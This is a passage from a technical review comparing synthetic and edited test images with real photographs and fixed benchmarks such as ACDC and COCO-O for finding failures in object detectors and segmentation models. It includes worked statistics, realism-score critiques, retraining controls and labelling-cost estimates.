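One study compared detectors' performance on generated images of partly hidden cars with their performance on composites made from real photographs. To make the composites, the researchers cut cars out of photographs with the Segment Anything Model and placed one car in front of another, hiding more or less of it. They made 600 images using six backgrounds and several types of car. Because the photographs showed the cars from the side, the comparison included only generated cars within ten degrees of a side view. The researchers then calculated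 the detectors' Mean Median Score (MMS) at different degrees of occlusion in both sets. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91.

The measure is Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's ranks in the two lists. If five detectors come in the same order in both lists except that two neighbours have swapped places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.90.

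Boreiko and colleagues present the result as evidence about the influence of occlusion. But they averaged the coefficient over the degrees of occlusion, which suggests that they ranked the detectors separately at each degree. If so, 0.91 mainly shows that the detectors come in nearly the same order on both kinds of image, not that occlusion does equal harm in both. The order could be identical even if hiding a third of a car worsened every detector's score by 5 points in one set and by 30 in the other.

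The correlation also can't show whether YOLOv5x6 misses more half-hidden cars than Faster R-CNN, because MMS depends on the scale of a detector's confidence scores in both sets.

The "real" images were also composites. They show real cars, but the cars have cut edges and lighting from another photograph, like the elephant pasted into the living room. The generated scenes also start from cut-out cars, so a detector that is sensitive to pasted edges would have trouble with both sets, and this problem would not show up in the comparison. A better check would be to photograph two parked cars, moving the camera sideways until one hides more of the other. This would take more work per scene, but every picture would be an ordinary photograph.

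### Forty segmentation models in real bad weather

For weather, real photographs are easier to find. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used them in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* to check a method called GenVal, testing whether generated images of a condition can predict how models will perform in it.

A ControlNet trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street photographs from European cities, turns a segmentation mask into a street scene. It was given masks from the Cityscapes validation set, with captions that ended in a new condition (fog, rain, snow, night or India). The ControlNet's training set included no photographs of these conditions, so the generator's ability to depict them came only from Stable Diffusion's original training. Each image took about four seconds to generate on a consumer graphics card.

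Loiseau and colleagues then tested 40 segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes. They compared each model's mean IoU on the generated images with its mean IoU on real photographs from ACDC, which covers fog, rain, snow and night, and from the Indian Driving Dataset. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if the 40 pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It also includes SDXL, which is a larger generator, and two older methods: TSIT, an image-to-image network trained on real photographs of the conditions, and a fog simulator that calculates how fog dims and scatters light.

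| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GenVal with SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

These correlations are only useful if they are higher than the correlation for a model's score on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, which requires no generated images. Models that do well on ordinary photographs tend to do well in other conditions too. For fog, the ordinary score has a correlation of 0.78 with the real results, so the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing. For night, its correlation is less than half of GenVal's 0.85. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so the generated night images account for about 72% of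 the differences between models on real night photographs, while the ordinary daytime scores account for less than 18%. Generated images are therefore most helpful where conditions differ most from the ones a model was trained on.

Few images are necessary. Loiseau and colleagues found that the correlation became stable at about 500.

This is good evidence that images with generated weather can rank models roughly correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how badly a model will do on real photographs. If three models score 20%, 30% and 40% on real photographs and 50%, 55% and 60% on generated ones, the correlation is 1, even though the worst model scores more than twice as high on the generated images.

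The 40 models are also easier to rank because they differ a lot, ranging from MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, to the largest versions of SegFormer. Eight of them are versions of SegFormer, so they are not 40 independent cases. A tester choosing between two similar models would need a finer comparison.

The results for single classes are the most relevant to systematic errors, and they are weaker. For cars, the correlation is between 0.61 and 0.78 in all five conditions, but it is only 0.32 for buses at night, 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles in India. Loiseau and colleagues point out that buses are rare in the night photographs and bicycles in the Indian ones. Rarity cannot explain the correlation of 0.07 for sky in rain, since most street photographs show some sky. Perhaps nearly all models recognise sky well, so the small differences between them are mostly noise. A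 tester who found that a model was unusually bad at segmenting walls in generated images of fog would have little reason to expect the same in real fog.

The labels may also contain errors. The generator has to follow a European street layout even when the caption specifies India. In the snow images, the mask still marks road and pavement that snow may have covered. Loiseau and colleagues defend this by noting that ACDC's annotators also looked at clear pictures of the same place to see what lay under the snow. But *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* reports that GenVal sometimes alters the street layout, in which case the mask no longer fits.

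Testers will most want to use the method where no real photographs exist. Loiseau and colleagues show generated images of streets that are flooded, covered in leaves or next to a burning building. Their success with night and snow makes these images more credible, but nobody can calculate a correlation for floods without photographs of floods. They suggest using such tests early, to discard weak models before more expensive tests on real data.

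### Unfamiliar objects and a control with cars

A separate experiment tested how the same 40 models react to objects they were never trained on. The researchers inpainted 42 kinds of object, including bathtubs, penguins and zebras, into Cityscapes photographs. A good model should be less certain about the pixels of these objects than about the road or the cars. The researchers compared several measures of this on the inpainted images with the models' results on real photographs of unusual objects on roads. The correlations were around 0.8 with 656 hand-picked inpainted images and somewhat lower with all 23,040, some of which showed partial objects or odd colours.

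To check whether the models were just reacting to signs of inpainting, the researchers also inpainted ordinary cars. The models responded to these much as they did to real cars, and quite differently from how they responded to the unfamiliar objects. This control rules out more than a reconstruction control would, because the generator had to draw a new object for both the ordinary cars and the unfamiliar objects. Testers could run a similar check on the generated purple SUVs by confirming that FCOS recognises easy generated cars about as often as easy real ones.

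### Why realism scores do not settle the matter

Many papers support their test images with a realism score instead, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The statistics that it compares describe features that a neural network extracts from the images. If there were only one feature, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two sets, the distance would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

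The full version does the same with many features and accounts for how they vary together. The calculation doesn't use the target model or the labels, so a set of images could have a good FID even if every mask were wrong.

GenVal's results let us check whether FID predicts how useful a set of test images is. This table lists the FID of several sets, measured against real photographs of the condition, alongside the correlations between model scores.

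| Condition | Test images | FID (lower is closer to real) | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Ordinary Cityscapes photographs | 236.5 | below 0.43 |
| Night | TSIT | 254.2 | 0.83 |
| Night | GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 180.2 | 0.85 |
| Fog | Ordinary Cityscapes photographs | 184.8 | 0.78 |
| Fog | Fog simulator | 182.8 | 0.82 |
| Fog | GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 163.3 | 0.77 |

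TSIT's night images are further from real night photographs, as measured by FID, than unaltered daytime photographs are. Yet models' scores on TSIT's images predict their scores on real night photographs almost as well as scores on GenVal's images do, and about twice as well as scores on the daytime photographs do. GenVal's fog images have the best FID, but scores on them have the lowest correlation with scores on real fog photographs. Loiseau and colleagues note that all the distances are high partly because streets are laid out differently in ACDC and Cityscapes, which is unrelated to the weather.

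Gen4Seg uses FID to compare its weather edits with older sets. Its images had the best scores in snow, rain and fog. At night, their FID was 186.7, worse than the 154.3 of Multi-weather, a set made in 2021 with an older type of generator. The paper suggests that diffusion models have trouble changing brightness and light. However, Gen4Seg's night images did better on the CLIP measure, with 96.5% passing as night scenes, against 90.6% for Multi-weather.

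It is also unclear which photographs the distances were measured against. The paper says they were photographs taken in normal conditions, but its table gives ACDC's own night photographs an FID of exactly 0, which is only possible if they were the reference. The table's values for GenVal's images are also close to those the GenVal paper reports against adverse-weather photographs. The reference for the night images was therefore probably ACDC's night photographs, in which case Gen4Seg's night images probably do differ more from real ones. If the reference was normal-condition photographs, a convincingly dark image should score poorly, and Gen4Seg's night result might be a good sign. The comparison includes no segmentation scores, so it doesn't show which set is the better test.

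Training results do not follow the FID scores either. Adding Gen4Seg's weather edits to the training data of HRNet, a convolutional network, raised its mean IoU on real night photographs by 9.7 points. This was its largest gain in any condition, although the night edits had the worst FID. SegFormer, trained the same way, gained only 1.7 points at night, its smallest gain. FID may still help a tester choose between two settings of the same generator, but a good FID is weak evidence that a model's failures on the images also occur in real photographs.

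### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing whether particular failures recur. They built a detailed computer model of a studio room and rendered household objects in it, such as a mug, a sandal and a hammer, in many positions and orientations. They then ran an ImageNet classifier on the renderings and, for each object, selected five renderings it classified correctly and five it misclassified.

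The researchers then rebuilt every selected scene in the actual room. A phone app laid the rendering over the camera's view so that the photographer could move the object until the two matched. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

Because half of the selected renderings were failures, this figure is easy to interpret. If the renderings predicted nothing, the expected agreement would be 50%, however often the classifier failed on the photographs. Let s be the share of the rendered successes that were also successes in the photograph, and f the share of the rendered failures that were also failures. Then

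(s + f) / 2 = 0.85, so s + f = 1.70.

The failure rate in the real room was f after a rendered failure and 1 − s after a rendered success. The difference is s + f − 1, or 70 percentage points. Since s cannot exceed 1, f must be at least 0.70, so at least 70% of the failures found in the simulator recurred in the real room.

This is strong evidence, but the case was favourable because Leclerc and colleagues reproduced the room's geometry, materials and lighting as closely as they could, and adjusted the surfaces of the scanned objects by hand. Even so, agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to model. This matters for cars, which are also shiny. Testers who generate an imaginary street also have no real street to match it to.

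The rebuilt scenes also varied only the object's position and orientation. In the simulator, the same researchers found that giving objects an animal-skin texture made the classifier wrong on 90–95% of the images it had previously got right. They did not test these textures on real objects, so the 85% does not apply to that result. The target model was a classifier, so the study also did not test whether a detector's errors in drawing boxes would recur in real photographs.

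### Looking for the purple SUV

Most testers cannot rebuild a foggy beach. They can search for photographs of the failing combination, but there may be very few. Suppose a tester finds 12 real photographs of small purple SUVs on foggy beaches, and FCOS recognises the car in all of them. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05,

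which gives p = 22%. Twelve photographs are therefore enough to reject the 62% failure rate from the generated images, but not enough to show that the combination is safe.

If FCOS fails on some of the photographs, the tester needs similar ones for comparison, because the detector may do just as badly on all small cars in fog. In the invented audit, size was the only attribute with a clear effect, and it is much easier to test than the full combination of attributes. The tester can take ordinary photographs in which FCOS finds the car, reduce them by factors of 2 and 4.5, and count how many detections disappear at each size. This test doesn't require an image generator or photographs of purple SUVs. If small size causes failures only in fog, the tester can repeat the test with real foggy photographs of cars of any colour.

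A tester can check weather edits in a similar way. ACDC includes pairs of photographs that show the same place in normal and adverse conditions. The tester could add snow to the normal photograph, measure how much the target model's score drops, and compare this with the drop on the real snowy photograph. If the model loses 25 points on the edited pictures and 12 on the real ones, the weakness is real, but the edited pictures make it look about twice as large. The two photographs in a pair would also differ in traffic and camera position, so the tester would need to compare averages over many pairs.

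### Retraining as a test

Some researchers look for indirect evidence by finding a weakness on generated images, adding such images to the training data, and testing whether the retrained model improves. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DILLEMA* for image classification and for segmentation of driving scenes. Like LANCE, their program has a language model change an image's caption, then generates a new picture with the same layout. They report that the new images revealed weaknesses and that targeted retraining made the models more robust. In a survey of 2,500 people, most judged the images valid and realistic.

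For segmentation, however, the images came from SHIFT, which is simulated. A model that improves on altered versions of simulated streets may only have adapted to the simulator or the generator. The survey is evidence that the images look right to people, but it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to real photographs.

In a 2026 study of camouflaged military vehicles, Stein and colleagues measured how retraining a detector affected its performance on real photographs. They first trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. They then trained further versions on a mix in which a quarter of the images were copies of the training photographs with camouflage added by one of two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit or FLUX.2. As a control,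 they trained another version on photographs with plain black bars drawn across them. The table shows mean AP on the real test photographs, in percent, averaged over three training runs. Multi-spectral camouflage is a covering meant to hide vehicles from other sensors as well as from the eye.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
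| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With FLUX.2 edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Qwen's edits raised the score on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles by 13.1 points without lowering it on ordinary vehicles. The gain is substantial, but the test covers only one detector and the researchers focus on the best of several mixing ratios.

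The researchers first measured the weakness on real photographs, so the study does not test whether a diagnosis made on synthetic images is right. It does show how much of a repair can come from something other than the intended attribute. Black bars look nothing like leaves or netting, but they produced 5.8 of the 13.1 points, apparently because training on partly hidden vehicles was enough for that share. If the researchers had tried only the bars, they could have reported a successful repair, but they could not have concluded that the detector needed to see camouflage.

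Models may not need generated rain images to improve on real rain photographs. In the Gen4Seg experiments, a standard augmentation that adds blur, fog and noise raised HRNet's score on real rain photographs from 44.2% to 50.8%, while generated weather scenes, which included rain, raised it only to 46.4%. Loiseau and colleagues used generated images to correct models' confidence scores. A set of images from mixed places and weathers improved calibration in real rain for all 40 models, and did so just as reliably after they removed the rain images, although the set still included hurricanes.

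Images can also be good for training but not for testing. When Loiseau and colleagues trained a model to notice unfamiliar objects, their full set of inpainted images worked about as well as the hand-picked ones, and so did an older method that pastes in objects from COCO photographs. For testing, the hand-picked images had been clearly better. An improvement after retraining therefore does not show that the images were accurate enough to diagnose the model.

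A placebo makes the evidence stronger. The tester trains one copy of the model on the intended edits and another on equally many irrelevant edits, then tests both on real photographs with and without the attribute. The part of the improvement that is specific to the attribute is

(T_with − P_with) − (T_without − P_without),

where T is the score after the intended edits and P the score after the placebo. Treating the black bars as the placebo for Qwen's edits gives (69.9 − 62.6) − (87.7 − 87.5) = 7.1 points. The published variation between training runs implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the whole effect. This does not include the uncertainty from having only 303 test photographs.

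The detector therefore learned something about camouflage from Qwen's edits that it did not learn from black bars. The edits added green and brown colours, broke up the vehicles' outlines and hid parts such as turrets, and any of these changes could have mattered. The black bars, used as a placebo, were also made by a different process. A closer placebo would use Qwen to make an unrelated change, such as painting the vehicles in bright colours, so that both copies of the detector were trained on images with the same generator's artefacts.

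A tester could train one copy of FCOS on images of small purple SUVs on foggy beaches and another on the same images with larger cars. If the first copy did better on real photographs of small cars, this would support the finding about size. It would not show whether purple, fog or beaches matter, because both copies would have been trained on them.

Training on edited images can also fail to fix a correctly identified weakness. Multi-spectral camouflage lowered the original detector's score by about 11 points, but training on Qwen's edits did not help because Qwen could not accurately depict this camouflage. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images that included real examples and raised the share of edited images in the detector's training mix to half. The detector's score rose to 79.8%, above the original 75.4%.

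## Coverage, validity and cost compared with fixed benchmarks

The audits described so far need a generator, people to check its images and usually several rounds of testing. With a fixed benchmark, a tester only has to download the labelled images, run the target model and compare its score with published ones.

### What the fixed benchmarks contain

Several of the studies above used photographs from ACDC as their real examples of bad weather. *ACDC* (2021) describes 4,006 street photographs in adverse conditions, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each has a label for every pixel, a mask of the areas where the content is hard to make out, and a matching photograph of the same scene in normal conditions. The current version also has labels for 1,503 of the normal photographs. The makers do not publish the labels of the 2,000 test images, so developers cannot train on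 them.

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers changes of style as well as weather. It contains 6,782 images collected from the internet, with 26,624 objects labelled using the 80 classes of COCO. The table lists its six groups of images, ordered from most to least visual detail kept, with the mean AP of two detectors in percent. On ordinary COCO photographs, this version of Faster R-CNN scores 37.4% and FCOS scores 36.6%.

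| Group | Images | Labelled objects | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 4,509 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Paintings | 954 | 4,879 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Handmade objects | 961 | 3,266 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Cartoons | 1,996 | 8,774 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Tattoos | 918 | 1,489 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| Sketches | 992 | 3,707 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Mao and colleagues found the images by combining search terms, such as "cartoon + dog". Most results showed one large object in the centre, so they added more objects to the search terms, as in "cartoon + dog + car". They also controlled how many images they took from each search, to keep the classes balanced.

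Corruption suites apply artificial damage to existing photographs. COCO-C, for example, applies 15 kinds, such as noise and JPEG compression, to COCO's test images. Noise and compression do not move objects, so the original bounding boxes remain correct. According to Mao and colleagues, Faster R-CNN loses about 50% of its mean AP on COCO-C and about 56% on COCO-O. They chose not to use synthetic images for COCO-O because changing an object's pose or shape is difficult and can leave artefacts.

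### Searching real photographs for failures

A third option is to search large collections of existing photographs for groups of images on which a model fails. One example is AdaVision, a testing tool from 2022. Boreiko and colleagues describe it as a human-guided search and as one of the few methods that look for systematic errors in detectors without needing attribute labels.

A tester can run such a search with an image-text model like CLIP. The tester types a description, such as "sports car behind another car", and the program ranks the photographs by how well they match it. The tester runs the detector on the best matches, marks its mistakes, and then changes the description or searches for photographs similar to the failures.

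The results are real photographs, so no generator can have caused the failures. The tester also doesn't have to draw boxes at this stage, only to see whether the detector made a mistake, such as missing a car, which takes much less time than outlining the car. But these judgements apply only to that detector's output, so to test another model on the same photographs, the tester has to look at them all again or label them.

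The ranking program can also hide failures. If CLIP does not recognise a sports car mostly covered by another car, it will rank that photograph low, and the tester will mainly see the easier examples. Describing the scene in several ways and checking a random sample of low-ranked photographs reduces this risk.

### Which combinations each method can reach

ACDC covers one adverse condition per recording, so it cannot test whether a model that handles rain and darkness separately also handles a rainy night. COCO-O groups rain, snow and fog together as weather, with about 56 labelled objects per class on average. This is enough to measure the overall effect of bad weather, but not to study small buses in fog. Image searches can also return few results for a combination of three ordinary words. Mao and colleagues give the example of "fog + bowl + tv".

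COCO-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to COCO's photographs, so it cannot test scenes that COCO lacks. If few of the originals show partly hidden sports cars, few of the corrupted copies will either.

Searching a larger collection helps, but rare combinations quickly exhaust it. Suppose that 0.5% of the cars in a collection are purple, 30% are SUVs, 0.1% are on beaches and 1% are in fog. If these attributes are independent and each photograph shows one car, the expected number of purple SUVs on foggy beaches is

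N × 0.005 × 0.30 × 0.001 × 0.01,

where N is the number of photographs. This gives 0.15 in a collection of ten million and 15 in a collection of a billion. These shares are invented, and real attributes are rarely independent, but each added attribute reduces the number in the same way.

A generator can produce a combination of object, colour and setting without a photograph of that combination, but it still depends on the photographs in its training data. Boreiko and colleagues say their method can extend beyond cars to objects that are well represented in that data. The method may therefore work for a purple SUV on a beach, because SUVs, beaches and the colour purple are all common separately, but fail for a farm machine that rarely appears in the data.

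Generators also draw some things badly, such as faces and night scenes. The Gen4Seg paper warns that they can inherit biases from their training data and even amplify them. If a request for "a taxi" almost always produces a yellow car, for example, a test of 1,000 taxis gives little evidence of how a model performs on taxis of other colours. A tester can specify the colour, but only after noticing that it needs to vary.

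Some of the gaps come from the editing method. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* leaves motion blur, lighting changes and object rotation to future work. CAFE edits one object per image, so it does not test whether a model can distinguish a toy bear from a real one in the same image.

A test can also cover many combinations without testing any of them well. CAFE contains 1,669 different pairs of valid and misleading prompts, of which 1,447 occur only once. This variety makes the overall error rate less dependent on a few common objects. But checking whether a model repeatedly confuses a particular pair, such as "vase" and "watermelon", would require more than one image of that pair.

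### What a score says about the cause

FCOS's mean AP is 10.7 points lower on COCO-O's weather images than on COCO. Bad weather probably causes much of this drop, but the two sets contain different photographs, and the weather images may also show smaller objects or more crowded scenes. Mao and colleagues did not create separate groups for occlusion, lighting or small size, and note that such difficulties are mixed into the existing groups. For instance, snow on a bicycle is a weather effect that also hides part of the bicycle.

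ACDC's paired photographs allow a closer comparison, although the traffic still differs between them.

Corrupted copies give the clearest evidence about cause, because each copy differs from the original only in the added corruption. If a detector finds a car in the original and misses it after compression, compression caused the miss. A real camera may not produce the same damage, however, and Mao and colleagues question how well simulated corruptions represent real conditions.

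Edited photographs can give similar evidence about colour, material or size if the tester rules out edit leakage and measures the generator's effect. The cause of an error is harder to establish with found photographs. If a model misses 50 sports cars, for example, most of them may also have been photographed at night or from a low angle. Comparing them with photographs that match in these respects helps, but it only controls for differences the tester has noticed.

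The correct answer is open to dispute in fixed benchmarks too. COCO-O's handmade objects, which include origami, toys and sculptures, keep the ordinary COCO classes, so a detector should label a carved dog "dog". In CAFE, a segmentation model should reject the phrase "living dog" for a crystal dog. A model that ignores the word "living" could therefore do well on COCO-O and badly on CAFE.

### How often failures occur in use

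A model's failure rate on real photographs does not necessarily match its failure rate in use. ACDC has roughly equal numbers of images for its four conditions by design, and COCO-O has many more cartoons than the cameras on most cars will record.

Known sampling makes it possible to correct for this. A version of SegFormer trained on ordinary city photographs has a mean IoU of 50.2% in ACDC's rain, 60.5% in fog, 48.9% in snow and 28.6% at night, an average of 47.0%. Suppose that half of the difficult driving in a particular city is in rain, 40% is at night and 10% is in snow. Weighting the scores accordingly gives

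0.5 × 50.2 + 0.4 × 28.6 + 0.1 × 48.9 = 41.4%.

This estimate is approximate because mean IoU pools pixels over a whole test set and does not combine exactly as a weighted average. The estimate also leaves out rainy nights, but it is better for that city than the published average.

A tester cannot reweight a set of selected failures in this way without also recording the images that the model handled correctly.

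The most direct way to measure a model's failures in use is to label a random sample of images from the cameras it is deployed with, but this works poorly for rare groups. If one image in 10,000 shows a half-hidden sports car, a sample needs about 100,000 images to contain ten of them. Generated images or a targeted search can be used to test how the model performs on such a group, and the random sample to estimate how common the group is.

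### Which model is better

The strongest argument for fixed benchmarks is that they test every model on the same images, so differences in image difficulty cannot explain differences between the models' scores.

Testing models on the same images also makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose detector A is right on 900 of 1,000 images and detector B on 880. If they were tested on two separate sets of images, the standard error of the two-point difference would be about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same images, and A alone was right on 50 and B alone on 30, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, less than half the difference.

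Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors on COCO-O, which allowed them to ask whether a detector was especially robust or just better in general. They fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and defined effective robustness as

ER = (mean AP on COCO-O) − 0.45 × (mean AP on COCO).

A positive ER means that the detector does better on the unusual images than its ordinary score would predict. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, scores 42.0% on COCO and 17.1% on COCO-O, so its ER is 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0 = −1.8. A version of Faster R-CNN with a larger network scores 41.2% on COCO and 20.0% on COCO-O, for an ER of about 1.5. Someone who expected unusual images would have reason to prefer it to DETR, despite its slightly lower COCO score.

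Mao and colleagues conclude that transformer-based detectors like DETR are more vulnerable than older designs. The same data shows that the problem is not transformers in general, which an audit of one detector could not have revealed. When they replaced only the backbone of Faster R-CNN, the part that extracts features from the image, with a transformer called PVTv2, its ER rose from −0.4 to 4.3.

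Fixed benchmarks also leave less room to choose a test that favours or disadvantages a particular model. In Yin and colleagues' 2024 results, Mask2Former beats Segmenter on all three colours (80.1% to 74.1% on violet objects, for example) but loses on all four materials (61.1% to 65.8% on wood). Someone promoting either model could pick a fair-looking set of edits on which that model wins.

Fixed benchmarks also involve choices about images and scoring. COCO-O's average gives tattoos as much weight as weather, which makes little sense for a driving system. But its designers chose that weighting before later models existed, so they could not have chosen it to help or harm those models. In an audit, the test designer often already knows the model and may have a stake in the result.

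Boreiko and colleagues say that testers must be open about the configurations they used, because otherwise someone could overstate a detector's robustness. Their ranking of YOLOv5x6 below Faster R-CNN depends on a score introduced in the same paper. Audits can gain some of the protection of a fixed benchmark if the tester writes down the attributes, number of images, thresholds and score in advance, and reports every combination tested, including those that caused no failures.

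### The cost of 1,000 usable images

Labelling is the main expense in creating a new set of photographs. *ACDC* reports 3.3 hours of labelling per image. At that rate, its 4,006 adverse photographs took about 13,200 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

In published work on generated and edited images, computing time ranges from about four to 50 seconds per image, and the share of images kept ranges from 4.4% to 99%.

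The budget below compares what it would take to obtain 1,000 usable street images. It gives two figures for people's time, one with an outline of a single car and one with a label for every pixel. It uses these values:

- Labelling every pixel takes 3.3 hours per image (published, ACDC).
- Outlining one car takes 2 minutes (assumed).
- Taking new photographs yields one usable picture per minute (assumed).
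- Looking at one photograph in a search takes 10 seconds (assumed), and either one in 10 or one in 1,000 is suitable (both assumed).
- Generating a scene takes 50 seconds (published, SCROD). Editing a photograph takes the same time (assumed).
- Reviewing one generated or edited image takes 30 seconds (assumed).
- Reviewers keep half of the images (assumed) or 4.4% of them (published, CAFE).
- Making a corrupted copy takes 1 second and needs no review (both assumed).
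- Edited and corrupted images start from photographs that already have labels (assumed).

| Route | Images to make or look at | Computing hours | People's hours, one car outlined | People's hours, every pixel labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 3,317 |
| Search, one in 10 suitable | 10,000 | not counted | 61 | 3,328 |
| Search, one in 1,000 suitable | 1,000,000 | not counted | 2,811 | 6,078 |
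| Corrupted copies | 1,000 | under 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited photographs, half kept | 2,000 | 28 | 17 | 17 |
| Edited photographs, 4.4% kept | 22,700 | 315 | 189 | 189 |
| Generated scenes, half kept | 2,000 | 28 | 17 | 3,317 |

The budget leaves out the time needed to write the software, which could easily exceed 17 hours, and the price of computing.

Editing has its largest advantage when the test needs a label for every pixel. Even if reviewers keep only 4.4% of the edits, editing takes people less time than the easier search as long as each review takes less than about nine minutes. If the test needs only one outlined car, editing can take more time. With strict selection, it would take less time than that search only if each review took less than about ten seconds.

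Much of the saving comes from using labels that already exist. If the tester first had to label 1,000 photographs, editing them would cost more than using them directly. Labelling only 100 photographs and making ten usable edits of each would reduce the labelling to 330 hours, but ten edits of one street provide less evidence than photographs of ten different streets.

SCROD gives the tester a mask of the car it placed, but no labels for the road, trees or buildings that the outpainting model adds. These missing labels make generated scenes expensive, as the last column shows. GenVal avoids the cost by starting from a complete mask.

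Whether synthetic or edited images are cheaper than real photographs depends most on how rare the scene is. A purple SUV costs about as much to generate as a common car, if the generator can draw one, but much more to find in a photograph. For an ordinary car in rain, a photograph may cost little more than a carefully checked edit, and there is no need to test separately whether the failure also occurs on real images.

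### When an audit becomes a fixed benchmark

Researchers often release the images from an audit. CAFE, Pascal-EA and ImageNet-D were all made to expose weaknesses in models, and anyone can now test a new model on them. Others can check the results and compare models on the same images, but the test no longer adapts to the model.

A benchmark can compare models unfairly if its makers chose the images because particular models failed on them. Suppose models A and B each fail on 50 of 1,000 scenes, and both fail on ten of the same scenes. On a benchmark built from A's 50 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000. A benchmark built from B's failures would reverse the result. ImageNet-D has this problem for the models that its makers used to select images. CAFE avoids it to some extent, because reviewers selected its images for the quality of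 the edit and the prompts.

Even scores on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. The 2024 and 2026 versions of Pascal-EA contain different edits. Mask2Former averages 77.7% on the three colours in the first version and 85.4% on the colour edits in the second. A reader who didn't check the version could mistake the difference for progress.

Fixed benchmarks can also be contaminated, because once images and labels are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. ACDC's unpublished test labels prevent this, but developers can still overfit by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best test score. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 0.9 points too high on average.

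Edited images can also carry over contamination from their sources. Pascal-EA uses photographs from Pascal VOC's validation set, and 1,239 of CAFE's 2,146 images come from COCO's. A model trained on those photographs and their labels has already been trained on many of the outlines that the edits preserve. New edits of the same photographs would not solve this, so the tester would need new photographs or newly generated scenes.

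Mao and colleagues found that detectors trained on huge numbers of image-text pairs did particularly well on COCO-O, whose images come from internet searches. Some of those pairs may include the same pictures, though probably without the bounding boxes. Even with no overlap, such training data probably contains many sketches and cartoons. COCO-O was designed to be unlike the photographs in COCO, but it is a weaker test of unfamiliar styles for a model that has seen those styles in training.

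A benchmark also ages because most models eventually do well on it, so it can no longer distinguish between them or show where they still fail. The world changes too, and photographs from 2021 cannot show how a detector handles a car design that appeared in 2025. A tester can add the new design to a generated test, but has to check that the generator has learned to draw it.

Testers can keep some of the advantages of both approaches by releasing some of the images and holding back the rest, or by publishing the full recipe and making new images for later tests. Comparing scores on old and new images can then reveal overfitting. If a model scores 85% on the released images and 75% on new ones, the new images may be harder. But if a model finished before the release scores 75% on both, overfitting or contamination is the more likely explanation.

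### Choosing a method

The choice between a fixed benchmark and an audit with synthetic or edited images depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer deciding between ten detectors should start with a fixed benchmark, because running ten separate audits would cost more and make the results harder to compare. A developer who has already chosen a detector and wants to know why it misses certain cars would learn little from another average score.

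| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which model copes best with bad weather or unusual styles? | A fixed benchmark such as ACDC or COCO-O | Its mix of images may not match the intended use |
| How much do noise and compression harm a model? | Corrupted copies, as in COCO-C | Artificial damage may differ from that of a real camera |
| Does one attribute, such as colour, cause failures? | Edited photographs with controls | The edit may change something else |
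| Does a model fail on a combination that few people have photographed? | Generated scenes | The generator may draw the combination badly |
| Does a suspected failure occur in real photographs? | A search of existing collections | There may be too few examples to rule it out |
| How often will the model fail in use? | A labelled random sample from its actual cameras | Rare failures need very large samples |
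| Has a new version corrected a known failure? | New images from the same recipe, plus a fixed benchmark | The repair may have made other scenes worse |
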